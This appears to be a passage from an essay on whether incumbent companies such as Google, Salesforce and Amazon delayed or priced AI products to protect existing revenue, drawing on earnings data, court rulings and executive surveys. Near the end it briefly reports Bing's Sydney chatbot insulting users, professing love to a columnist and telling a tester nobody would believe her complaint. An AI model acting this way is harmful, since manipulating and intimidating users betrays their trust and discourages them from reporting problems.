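Search revenue may also have slowed Google down even if no one feared losing it. Praveen Seshadri, who left the company in early 2023, wrote that it had no mission or urgency, and blamed "a money-printing machine called 'Ads'" for hiding its faults. Another former employee told Kahn that managers expected new ideas to have such a large impact that almost none could qualify. This resembles Christensen's account of how good companies turn down small markets, since a chatbot with no obvious way to make money would have looked tiny beside a search business with $160 billion in annual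 revenue.

Google's alarm in December 2022 doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because a successful rival weakens all the reasons for waiting. The speed of Google's response suggests why waiting had seemed to carry little risk, since the company already had most of what it needed to build Bard. It may have overestimated this advantage. In June 2023 Bard's website had 142.6 million visits, compared with 1.8 billion for ChatGPT's.

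Concern about its reputation is the best-supported reason for Google keeping Meena and LaMDA internal, and ChatGPT is the best explanation for why it stopped waiting. Fear of losing advertising revenue may also have contributed, but this is plausible mostly because so much revenue was at stake.

### Evidence from the antitrust case

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby names reputation, advertising and antitrust as constraints on Google in this period. Including antitrust is reasonable because the US Department of Justice sued Google over its dominance of search in October 2020, and the case was under way for nearly all of LaMDA's development.

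One person familiar with the company told the Journal that executives had said AI answers must not upset the website owners who depend on Google for visitors, and that linking to sources was part of the solution. OpenAI had no search engine sending visitors to websites, so it had less reason to worry about upsetting their owners.

But antitrust risk did not stop Google from releasing AI search later, when the risk was greater. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States in May 2025, while the judge was still deciding on remedies. By then, strong AI competitors somewhat helped Google's legal case, because it could argue that they already threatened its dominance.

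Mehta's court ruling describes a 2020 Google study that found the company would not lose search revenue even if it made its search results significantly worse. If so, Google had little to gain that year from improving them. This puts its position in 2020 close to that of the incumbent without rivals in the economic models. However, the study was not about chatbots, and it doesn't show that anyone considered it when deciding what to do with Meena.

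Testimony from the remedies hearing suggests that the pressure had grown by 2025. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, told the court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and he attributed the fall to people using AI instead. Google responded that its total number of searches was still growing, including searches from Apple devices. Both could be right, since iPhone owners can also search in Google's own app. Even so, Cue's testimony gave Google good reason to think that some of its customers were about to leave.

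### AI answers arrive in search

Google put Bard on a separate website and did not present it as a search tool. Krawczyk described it as "a creative collaborator", something to help people develop their own ideas. That description suited a chatbot that got facts wrong, and it also kept Bard separate from the searches that earned Google's money.

Google showed its first AI answers in search at its conference in May 2023, under the name Search Generative Experience, and called the feature an experiment. The answers took several seconds to appear, and users found the system copying text from websites without linking to them. Pichai gave a parent looking up a child's dose of Tylenol as an example of a search that Google had to get right. Elizabeth Reid, the vice-president in charge of search, was testing ads in different positions around the answers, and the company did not yet know whether these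 ads would earn as much as ordinary search ads.

Google took another year to release AI Overviews to the American public. Quality and advertising both needed work during that year, so we can't tell from the length of the wait which of them caused it. Google was also under less pressure than the headlines of early 2023 suggested. After Microsoft launched the new Bing, Google's share of the search market rose slightly to 93.1%, while Bing's stayed at about 2.8%. But in a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 650 Americans in May 2023, 60% of those aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT questions to using Google Search. Market share among search engines would not reflect people who had stopped using them for some of their questions.

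Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, one advised a user to put glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. People mocked the answer online, and Google corrected the system. Dean had worried about this sort of public failure in 2022, but it did the business no obvious harm, and search revenue kept growing. Either Google's executives had overestimated the danger or the public had become more tolerant since then.

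AI Overviews also turned out to be fairly safe for revenue. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in 2025 that searches with these summaries earned about as much as searches without them. Hiding the summaries in Agarwal and Sen's experiment likewise made no detectable difference to ad clicks. AI Mode was riskier because it replaces the page where Google had learned to sell ads.

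Google's promotion of AI Mode shows little sign that the company feared losing that revenue. According to Rijo, Google began testing an AI Mode button inside the search bar on its home page a few weeks after the American launch. In December 2025 it began a worldwide test on phones that took people from an AI Overview straight into AI Mode. By June 2026 Google Search still had no setting for turning off either feature. Axios reported that Google announced a redesigned search box at its May 2026 conference that would take both short searches and long, chatbot-style conversations.

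Google has been less willing to abandon the old search page. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind posted that AI Mode would become the default way to search, then explained two days later that he had not meant it would replace the main search page. Google may have wanted to protect its ad revenue or keep users who dislike AI Mode, or Kilpatrick may have written carelessly.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment could not show whether Google keeps AI answers off the searches that advertisers pay most for. An audit could provide better evidence by comparing similar questions with very different ad prices. For example, "how does a mortgage broker get paid" and "how does a football referee get paid" call for the same kind of answer, but advertisers would presumably pay far more to appear beside the first. If, across thousands of such pairs, Google showed AI answers much less often for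 the question with the more expensive ads, protecting revenue would be a likely explanation. The auditor would still have to account for the possibility that Google is more careful with financial advice.

Google's early plans do not suggest that it meant to keep generative AI out of searches that advertisers value. In 2023 it told the Journal that it thought generative AI would be most useful for questions with no single right answer. These include "which laptop should I buy for university", a search that laptop makers would pay to advertise on.

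### The third quarter of 2026

Search revenue showed little sign of trouble for more than a year after AI Mode opened to all Americans. Pichai reported growth of 17% for the last quarter of 2025 in Google's *Q4 earnings call* and 19% for the first quarter of 2026 in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). Growth slowed to 17% in the second quarter and 12% in the third, when search brought in $63.35 billion.

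Schindler attributed the slowdown to AI Mode's lower monetisation, currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026). Google did not reveal how much less AI Mode earns than traditional search. Pichai gave no figure for the growth in searches, which was the fastest in five years, according to Abu-Fadel's *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (2026). Without those two figures, outsiders can't calculate how much of the slowdown AI Mode caused.

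*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from Alphabet's quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4%, which together account for the 12%. Over the first nine months of the year, clicks rose 11% and the price again rose 4%, so clicks must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half. The slowdown therefore came from slower growth in ad clicks, since their price kept rising at the same rate.

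This fits a shift towards AI Mode, if people click on fewer ads there. A general loss of interest among advertisers explains it less well, because advertisers bid against each other for clicks, and weaker demand should also have slowed the rise in price. Some advertisers are leaving. Landymore cites a marketer who cut one client's search budget from $2,000 a month to $500 and spent the money on streaming services and Reddit instead. But fewer advertisers competing for fewer clicks could leave the price about the same, so the filing doesn't rule this explanation out. Alphabet's count also includes ad clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and its app store, so it doesn't show the change in Search alone.

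Search's revenue growth fell from 17% to 12%, and Google attributes only part of that slowdown to AI Mode. However, AI Mode could have caused all of it even if most people weren't using it. Search brought in about $56.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so the five-point drop is worth around $2.8 billion. If an AI Mode search earned half as much as an ordinary one, and every AI Mode search replaced an ordinary one, Google would lose that much if about another 9% of searches moved to AI Mode.

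### How many extra searches would pay for AI Mode

Schindler offered investors some reassurance by saying that most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google.

If 100 ordinary searches earned $1 each and 20 of them moved to AI Mode, where a search earned 50 cents, revenue would fall from $100 to $90. To earn back the $10, Google would need 20 more AI Mode searches, a 20% increase in total searches.

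More generally, let s be the share of searches that move to the new format and k the fraction of the old revenue that a search there earns. The move costs s(1 − k) of the original revenue, and each extra search earns back only k. The number of extra searches needed, as a share of the original total, is therefore

s(1 − k) / k.

If the extra searches were ordinary ones instead, they would have to grow by only s(1 − k), which is 10% in the example.

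| What an AI Mode search earns, compared with an ordinary one | Extra searches needed if 20% move | Extra searches needed if 40% move | Share of AI Mode searches that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% | 120% | 75% |

The last column does not depend on how many searches move. In the example, 20 of AI Mode's 40 searches are new. AI Mode pays for itself when the share of its searches that are new is at least 1 − k. If Schindler is right that most of them are new, Google breaks even or better as long as an AI Mode search earns at least half as much as an ordinary one. If it earns a quarter as much, at least three quarters of AI Mode searches must be new for Google to break even.

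The same rule covers customers who were about to leave, because a search that Google keeps from a rival is worth as much as a new one. If half of the 20 people who moved to AI Mode would otherwise have asked ChatGPT, Google would have earned $90 without AI Mode, the same as it earns with it. Keeping these customers could therefore justify launching AI Mode even if the total number of searches did not grow.

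How many searches are new depends partly on how Google counts them. Someone comparing washing machines might once have typed a single search and opened several websites. In AI Mode, the same person might ask three questions, which would look like two extra searches if Google counted each one, even though the person would still buy only one machine. Pichai has said that AI Mode searches are about three times as long as ordinary ones. This could make them more valuable, since it is easier to match ads to people who describe exactly what they want. However, Schindler said that many AI Mode questions come from people who are still early in their decision. Those people may be further from buying.

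The formula also leaves out costs. Suppose an ordinary search brings in 10 cents and costs 1 cent to run, while an AI Mode search brings in 5 cents and costs 2. Revenue per search falls by half, but profit falls by two-thirds, from 9 cents to 3. If 20% of searches move to AI Mode and any added searches also happen there, total searches would have to grow by 40% to restore profit, compared with 20% to restore revenue. Shareholders can therefore be disappointed by a quarter in which searches grew quickly.

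### Why Alphabet's shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004. Four out of five shares in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026), so the rest of the market wasn't responsible. Journalists disagreed about the cause. The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026) put search in its headline, while Miller's *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (2026) emphasised spending on AI.

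The results also raised concerns unrelated to search. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports record capital spending of $51.4 billion, mostly on building and equipping data centres, and negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. The business had generated $42.3 billion of cash, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), so Alphabet spent more than it took in. It expected capital spending to increase significantly again in 2027. It had also committed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, according to Rijo.

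Alphabet earned $2.12 per share, when analysts had expected about $3.01. Most of the shortfall came from its shareholdings in other companies and had little to do with search or data centres. Alphabet lost $8.66 billion on those shareholdings, or roughly $0.70 per Alphabet share before tax, after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier. Xinhua reports that operating profit, which excludes such losses, rose by 30%.

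Investors should respond mainly to what they did not already know, so the sharp slowdown in search is a somewhat stronger explanation for the 12.6% move than spending is. The slowdown was new, whereas Alphabet had already reported negative free cash flow in July and left its 2026 spending forecast unchanged in October. However, at least some of the news about 2027 spending was also new, and the market reacted to everything at once, so nobody can confidently divide the move between the two.

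The fall wiped out nearly $500 billion of market value, which shows that investors were thinking about more than a single quarter. If AI Mode had caused the entire slowdown and kept reducing revenue by $2.8 billion a quarter, the lost revenue would take more than forty years to reach that amount. Investors must have become more pessimistic about how fast search would grow, how much of its profit AI spending would consume, or both. The two worries reinforce each other, because search profits help pay for the data centres. Axios had pointed out in May that Google's strong existing business let it invest in AI without having to raise money constantly like its rivals.

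That reaction gave Google's managers a much more concrete reason to fear cannibalisation than anyone there had in 2020. They could respond by making AI Mode harder to find, which would reduce s in the formula, or by earning more from each AI Mode search, which would increase k. Apart from the disputed report of a missing button, the evidence so far suggests they are trying to earn more from each search. Google was taking AI Mode ads to more countries that week, and Abu-Fadel reports that in the United States it was introducing ads that can appear in the middle of a longer conversation.

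## What software, service and retail companies say, charge and block

Google sells ads beside its answers, so it can try to earn more from AI Mode without charging users. Most other companies whose revenue is at risk from AI charge their customers directly, so they have to price the AI system. Outsiders can get some idea from that price of how much existing revenue the company expects the system to replace.

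### What an agent does to per-user revenue

Suppose a software company charges $100 a month for each of 1,000 users. It releases an agent that does part of their work, so its customers pay for 30% fewer users. Monthly revenue falls from $100,000 to $70,000. To replace the lost $30,000, the company must earn about $43 a month from the agent for each of the 700 remaining users, before computing costs. If running the agent costs 40 cents per dollar of agent revenue, the company must earn about $71 per user.

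If customers pay p per user and cut a share f of their users, the vendor has to earn pf / (1 − f) from the agent per remaining user to replace the lost revenue. At a price of $100 per user, that is $11 when customers cut 10% of users, $100 when they cut half, and $233 when they cut 70%. An agent that replaces more users is therefore harder to sell as an add-on for those who remain.

However, customers save much more than license fees. If each of the 300 former users cost $5,000 a month to employ, customers save $1.5 million a month in pay, and the $30,000 that the software company needs is 2% of that. The company could charge several times as much and still leave customers far better off. The main obstacle to charging more is competition, because a challenger has no seat revenue to lose. It gains from selling an agent at any price above its computing costs, and the incumbent may have to match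 that price.

### How Salesforce has priced its agents

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, and charges mostly per user. In 2024 it launched AI agents called Agentforce at $2 a conversation. The following May, Salesforce (2025) added a charge of 10 cents for each action an agent takes. At that rate, an agent would have to take 1,000 actions a month, or nearly 50 every working day, to replace the revenue from one user at $100 a month.

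Many customers preferred a predictable bill, and Salesforce moved back towards charging per user. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, thought the company could justify charging three or four times as much for tools up to ten times as valuable. Tripling the price per user would keep Salesforce's revenue level even if customers cut two-thirds of their users. Such an increase would explain why the company told investors it wasn't worried about customers employing fewer people, but it still has to persuade customers to pay the higher price.

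Salesforce's new contract gives customers unlimited use of Agentforce and some data products for a fixed fee over two or three years. According to Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors*, Salesforce's chief revenue officer, Miguel Milano, said the company was willing to lose money on some AI deals. TechRadar's *Salesforce says it's OK with losing money on AI agents* reports that the company expects to earn more from these customers later.

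Salesforce made the agent cheap for these customers, which looks more like pre-emption. A company trying mainly to protect its old sales would probably have made the agent expensive to use. But the contract may also protect seat revenue for a while, because a customer that lays off a third of its support staff in the first year may still owe the full fee until the contract ends.

In August 2026 Benioff told investors that customers could also pay based on results. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”* relays a report that contracts can base the fee on the extra revenue an agent brings in or the money it saves in customer service. Benioff acknowledged that Salesforce was following start-ups in doing this. Two customer-service companies, Sierra and Fin, already charged only for completed tasks, and Salesforce was buying Fin for $3.6 billion.

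A seller that charges for results no longer loses money just because its customers need fewer users, but it has to show that the agent produced the result. The payments company Stripe has warned that customers may dispute that link, since a rise in sales could come from a marketing campaign or the time of year.

Other companies still charge per seat but have added usage charges. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reports that monday.com, which sells project-management software, now charges for seats plus AI credits. Nordqvist's *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (2026) reports that Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, set 3 December 2026 as the start date for most of its new usage charges, which cover AI credits, steps in automated workflows, and some customer requests that an agent resolves without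 human help. Income from usage charges can grow while the number of seats falls, so an incumbent with these charges has less reason to hold back its agent.

Changing the pricing model is also risky. 董 notes that the software company Splunk's revenue fell temporarily when it moved from licenses to subscriptions. A company might therefore delay releasing an agent because it fears a similar transition, even if it expects the agent to earn more in the end.

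### Have agents replaced seats?

Benioff described Salesforce's seats as "durable" when the company announced results on 2 December 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that revenue in the quarter to October was $11.63 billion, up 13% from a year earlier. But according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought since the earlier quarter. Without Informatica, revenue would have grown between 8% and 9%. Salesforce forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter, less than analysts had hoped for, and its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading.

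These figures rule out a collapse in seats, but little else. Agents might be adding revenue while the number of seats slowly declines, or they might have had little effect on revenue or seats.

Salesforce's AI figures do not show how much its agents add to revenue. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period under a restated measure. Customers with unlimited contracts pay nothing extra for more tasks, so the increase may have brought in little money. According to earlier company figures, Agentforce and a data product, Data 360, had annual recurring revenue of about $3.9 billion, roughly 8% of the revenue Salesforce expects for the year, but it is not clear how much of that came from agents.

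Jadeja (2026) writes in *Salesforce Just Stopped Reporting Agentforce Revenue. Here's What It Means for Shareholders* that Salesforce has stopped reporting Agentforce revenue, and asks whether the change hides a slowdown. The reason may be innocent, because when a customer pays one fee for several products, any split of the fee among them is partly arbitrary. Either way, outsiders can no longer compare Agentforce revenue with what Salesforce loses in seat revenue.

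### Firms that bill by the hour

If AI saves a law firm four hours on a ten-hour job at $400 an hour, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400, unless the firm has agreed a fixed fee.

The firm's loss depends on what its lawyers do with the four hours. If they spend them on other work at the same rate, the firm earns another $1,600 and is back to $4,000. If the firm instead charged a fixed fee of $3,200 for the original job, the client would save $800 and the firm would earn $4,800 in the same ten hours, including the $1,600 from other work. So a busy firm has good reason to use AI, but a firm short of work has reason to avoid it if clients pay by the hour.

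Professional rules limit how much American lawyers can profit from the time AI saves them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for time they actually worked. It adds that if AI makes a job much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable.

Some law firms have automated billable work despite the risk of losing fees. Robert Couture of Harvard Law School's Center on the Legal Profession interviewed leaders at large American law firms for a 2025 article. One firm had built a system that cut the time an associate spent responding to a complaint from 16 hours to a few minutes. None of the firms expected to need fewer lawyers. Large firms that agree to talk about AI may be unusually keen on it, so these interviews don't show that fear of losing fees is rare.

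IT services companies, which write and maintain software for other businesses, face larger changes because AI is so good at programming. Roland Berger's *The age of intelligent services* puts the productivity gain at 30% to 50% for coding, testing and documentation. At those rates, a team would finish a 100-hour job in 67 to 77 hours, and a company that bills by the hour would lose 23% to 33% of the fee. Roland Berger, a consultancy, advises companies on such changes, so it has an interest in making them sound urgent.

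Blangeois and Lebrument (2026), in *The cannibal's mandate*, studied how leading companies in this industry talk about the problem. They used software to identify recurring topics in 124 earnings call transcripts from 2019 to 2024, then read and interpreted the passages. Executives told investors about the new things AI would do for clients and how well their own staff were mastering it. Blangeois and Lebrument argue that this lets leaders appear in control while they put off confronting how AI erodes a business based on selling effort.

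The transcripts cannot show what executives believed in private. A company that avoided the subject might have been worried about losing fees, or it might have expected enough new work to replace them. The transcripts also stop in 2024, before agents could do many of the longer programming tasks they can do now.

### Chegg and the cost of candour

Chegg sold homework help to students for a monthly subscription, and human experts wrote the answers. In May 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was making it harder to attract new customers. Chegg's shares lost almost half their value the next day. In October 2025 the company announced it was cutting 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google.

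In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's launch, Chegg announced an AI tutor built with OpenAI's GPT-4. People often cite the company as one that responded too slowly. It might have acted sooner, but it did not ignore ChatGPT. An earlier start might not have saved it, because students could get answers from ChatGPT for free and Chegg could not have kept OpenAI out of the market by launching first.

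Fear of cannibalisation is also a weak explanation for any delay by Chegg. The company could have included an AI tutor in its existing subscription without replacing any sales, and the tutor would have reduced what it paid experts. Chegg was probably more worried about wrong answers, or underestimated chatbots. Its collapse shows that a company can lose revenue to AI without having held back a product to protect that revenue.

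The episode gave other executives a reason to be less candid, and the fall in Alphabet's shares in October 2026 may have done the same. Securities law discourages executives from lying about lost revenue, but they still have a lot of choice about which figures to emphasise. An executive's silence about cannibalisation is therefore poor evidence that the company isn't worried about it.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

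The best documented case of an incumbent trying to block an outside agent is Amazon's attempt to block the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI start-up Perplexity. The assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Comet sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

The disagreement began before Comet existed. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that in November 2024 the start-up had placed orders for customers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. This could make it hard for those customers to return what they had bought. Perplexity agreed to stop, but its new assistant, Comet, began shopping on Amazon when it launched in 2025.

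Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent, citing risks to the shopping experience, customer trust and data security, but Perplexity refused. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

These concerns are reasonable. Comet's assistant works inside accounts that hold people's addresses and payment details, and if it orders the wrong thing, the buyer may well complain to Amazon. But Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests the real issue may be the tens of billions of dollars it could lose, since an agent doesn't look at ads as a person does. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Perplexity made much the same argument in court, saying its product undermined Amazon's advertising and attempts to sell shoppers extra items.

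Amazon was not opposed to shopping agents in general. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* notes that Amazon had demonstrated its own agent, Buy for Me, in April 2025. CX Dive reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was enthusiastic about AI shopping, and concludes that the company wanted to work with outside agents on its own terms.

A retailer earns more by blocking an outside shopping agent only if enough shoppers return to its website. Suppose Amazon earns $10 from an order, $7 from the sale and $3 from ads the shopper sees. An agent ignores the ads, so the same order brings in $7. If Amazon blocks the agent and every shopper returns to the website, it keeps the full $10. If more than 30% of them buy elsewhere, it would have earned more by letting the agent in. A retailer with very loyal customers can therefore profit from blocking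 agents, while a small shop that few people visit directly probably can't.

PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents* reports that Amazon had already changed its website's code in 2025 to keep out agents from Google, and had taken similar steps against Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity. This fits a wish to protect revenue somewhat better than a concern for safety alone, which might have led Amazon to block only careless agents. But shopping agents were new, and a cautious company might have excluded them all until it knew which ones to trust. Perplexity also refused to identify its agent, so nobody found out whether Amazon would have admitted an openly labelled one.

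Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the company to keep its agents out. The appeals court suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and that the user was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. The court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

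The case has gone back to the lower court, and the ruling on the ban did not depend on whether Amazon was protecting its ads. The ruling makes blocking agents harder, but Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. It could also try to detect and block agents technically.

### Slack, and charging for access

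In May 2025, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, Slack, tightened its rules to stop other software companies from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk or using the data to train language models. This was a serious problem for companies such as Glean, whose AI search tool covers all the programs a business uses and works best with its own index of their contents. Slack offered a different connection that lets outside tools search messages without keeping copies.

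Salesforce presented the change as a way to protect customers' data. Copying all of a company's messages to another company's servers is risky, and an employee might find a private conversation there that Slack would have hidden. But Salesforce also sells AI tools that search Slack, and the new rules made its competitors' tools slower or less complete. Customers could no longer have Glean index their own messages, even if they were happy to accept the risk.

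In 2026 Salesforce launched Claudeforce, which lets people do much of their Salesforce work by asking Anthropic's Claude, without opening Salesforce's own programs. A similar connection to ChatGPT followed in December. According to 董, Salesforce planned to earn money whenever an outside AI system used data held in its programs, and customers would need a more expensive subscription to get Claudeforce.

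Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's product marketing chief, told reporters that customers' existing permissions and controls carry over to these connections, Wheatley reports. This is a real security benefit, but it also means that the secure way to connect an outside AI system is the one Salesforce charges for, so we can't tell from the company's conduct whether security or revenue mattered more.

Charging for access can make up for lost seats, just as charging for an agent can. If 300 of the 1,000 users in the earlier example stopped opening the software and used Claude instead, the seller could replace their $30,000 by charging each of them $100 a month for the connection. The seller would no longer care whose AI system they preferred. An incumbent with data that customers can't easily move is in a good position to do this, so it has less reason to delay its own agent or block other companies'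 agents.

### What executives have told researchers

Large surveys of executives could in principle show how often fear of losing revenue delays AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the companies used AI, and that larger and younger companies were more likely to use it.

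Over the same months, only 18% of American companies used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing, according to US Census Bureau data reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). Weighting companies by number of employees raises the figure to 32%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how researchers define use. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI activity can lead to different conclusions.

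Neither figure measures how many companies are holding back an AI product. The questions Yotzov and colleagues describe are about AI use and its effects on jobs and productivity. A software company that uses AI to write emails would count as a user even if it had delayed releasing an AI agent to protect its revenue from per-seat licences.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives and came closer to the question by asking those whose companies had not spent money on AI why they hadn't. The most common reason, chosen by 42%, was that the technology was too immature. Untrained workers and privacy concerns came next at 36% each, and 18% thought AI was too expensive.

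The possible answers did not include a fear of losing existing sales, so an executive with that worry would have had to choose "Other" and write it in. Only companies that had spent nothing on AI in the past year received the question, which would leave out almost any incumbent with a working AI product to withhold. Executives also answered a separate question about whether AI had raised or lowered their revenue, but a company that avoided a loss by delaying a product would have had no loss to report.

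The surveys are more useful for judging how soon software companies might lose seats. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their company over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. If the number of users fell at the same rate, the seller with 1,000 users would lose seven users and about $700 a month.

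That supports Benioff's description of seats as durable, at least for now. Cuts may be much larger than average in customer service, where agents are most advanced. Companies can also cancel seats without dismissing anyone if employees get what they need from Claude or ChatGPT. But most customers don't seem to be planning cuts on the scale of 30%, so any managers at software companies who are delaying agents because they expect to lose that share of their users soon may be overestimating that loss.

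A future survey could ask executives directly whether they had delayed an AI product to protect existing sales, though many would be reluctant to admit it. Researchers could get around this with a list experiment. They would show half the executives four ordinary reasons for delaying a product, and the other half the same four plus the fear of losing existing sales. Each executive would say only how many of the reasons had applied at their company. If the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference would suggest that about 30% of the companies had delayed a product to protect their sales.

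## Comparing what incumbents and challengers released

Until someone runs such a survey, the next best evidence comes from comparing companies that had similar technology but different amounts of revenue to lose. The comparison starts at the end of November 2022, when at least six American companies had a working chatbot.

| Company and chatbot | Who could use it | Revenue it might have replaced |
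|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA | Staff and invited testers | Search advertising, most of the company's revenue |
| Microsoft, Sydney | Some Bing users in India | Advertising on about 3% of searches |
| Meta, BlenderBot 3 | Any adult in the United States | Hardly any |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | The public | Hardly any |
| Character.AI | The public | None |
| Anthropic, Claude | Staff and a few testers | None |

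Five of the six companies fit the idea that fear of losing revenue holds companies back, but this count is weak evidence and less useful than the details of each case. Google had the most to lose and kept LaMDA from the public, while four companies with little to lose let outsiders use their chatbots. Anthropic is the exception, because it also had little to lose but kept its chatbot private. Since two of the six companies kept their chatbots private, there was a one-in-three chance that Google would be one of them even if revenue had no influence.

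### ChatGPT and Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company earned a little by selling developers access to its models, and a free chatbot put hardly any of that revenue at risk. OpenAI had used human ratings to train ChatGPT to refuse improper requests, and it ran a separate filter to catch some unsafe content. Its launch announcement admitted that the chatbot would still sometimes follow harmful instructions. The company said it wanted feedback from users and described the release as part of its "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models and learning from how people use each one.

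OpenAI's staff seem to have seen the launch of ChatGPT as a small experiment rather than a bold gamble. Willison (2023) quotes an account in which many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise the launch had happened. Some of those who knew bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days.

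Microsoft opened its new Bing to a limited number of users on 7 February 2023. According to Fortune (2023), Nadella told The Verge that Google was "the 800-pound gorilla" in search and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". He also told the Financial Times that profit margins in search would fall permanently, which would hurt Google far more than Microsoft.

Within days, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Other users said it insulted them and argued with them. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions per session and 50 per day because long sessions could confuse the model, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Microsoft could easily have set this limit from the start.

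Microsoft had also received warnings. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to rush its model into Bing without further training. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. The user said that Sydney had become rude and told her that nobody would believe her if she reported it. Microsoft confirmed it had been testing earlier versions of Sydney in India since late 2020.

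Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said after the columnist's conversation that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but if the complaint was genuine, a user had found this problem outside the lab eleven weeks before the launch. The Microsoft representative who answered her apparently had no idea what she was talking about, so the people in charge of Bing may never have heard of her complaint. In that case Microsoft was careless but did not knowingly accept the danger.

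On the day of the launch, Nadella gave Fortt Knox a reason for moving quickly. AI products improve with use, he said, so it was important "not to be in a lab". Google could have made the same argument for releasing LaMDA, but it would have put far more searches at risk while the product improved. Bing's share of searches barely moved, and Nadella later attributed his talk of taking on Google to "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

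### The engineers who left Google

Character.AI is the closest comparison, because the same people worked on similar technology at an incumbent and then at a challenger. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had pressed Google to release Meena and LaMDA. Pichai personally asked them to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021. "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said later, in an interview quoted by Fox Business.

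Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Users could talk to characters modelled on celebrities, cartoon figures or therapists, or invent their own. The company filtered sexual content and displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. It accepted American users aged 13 and over.

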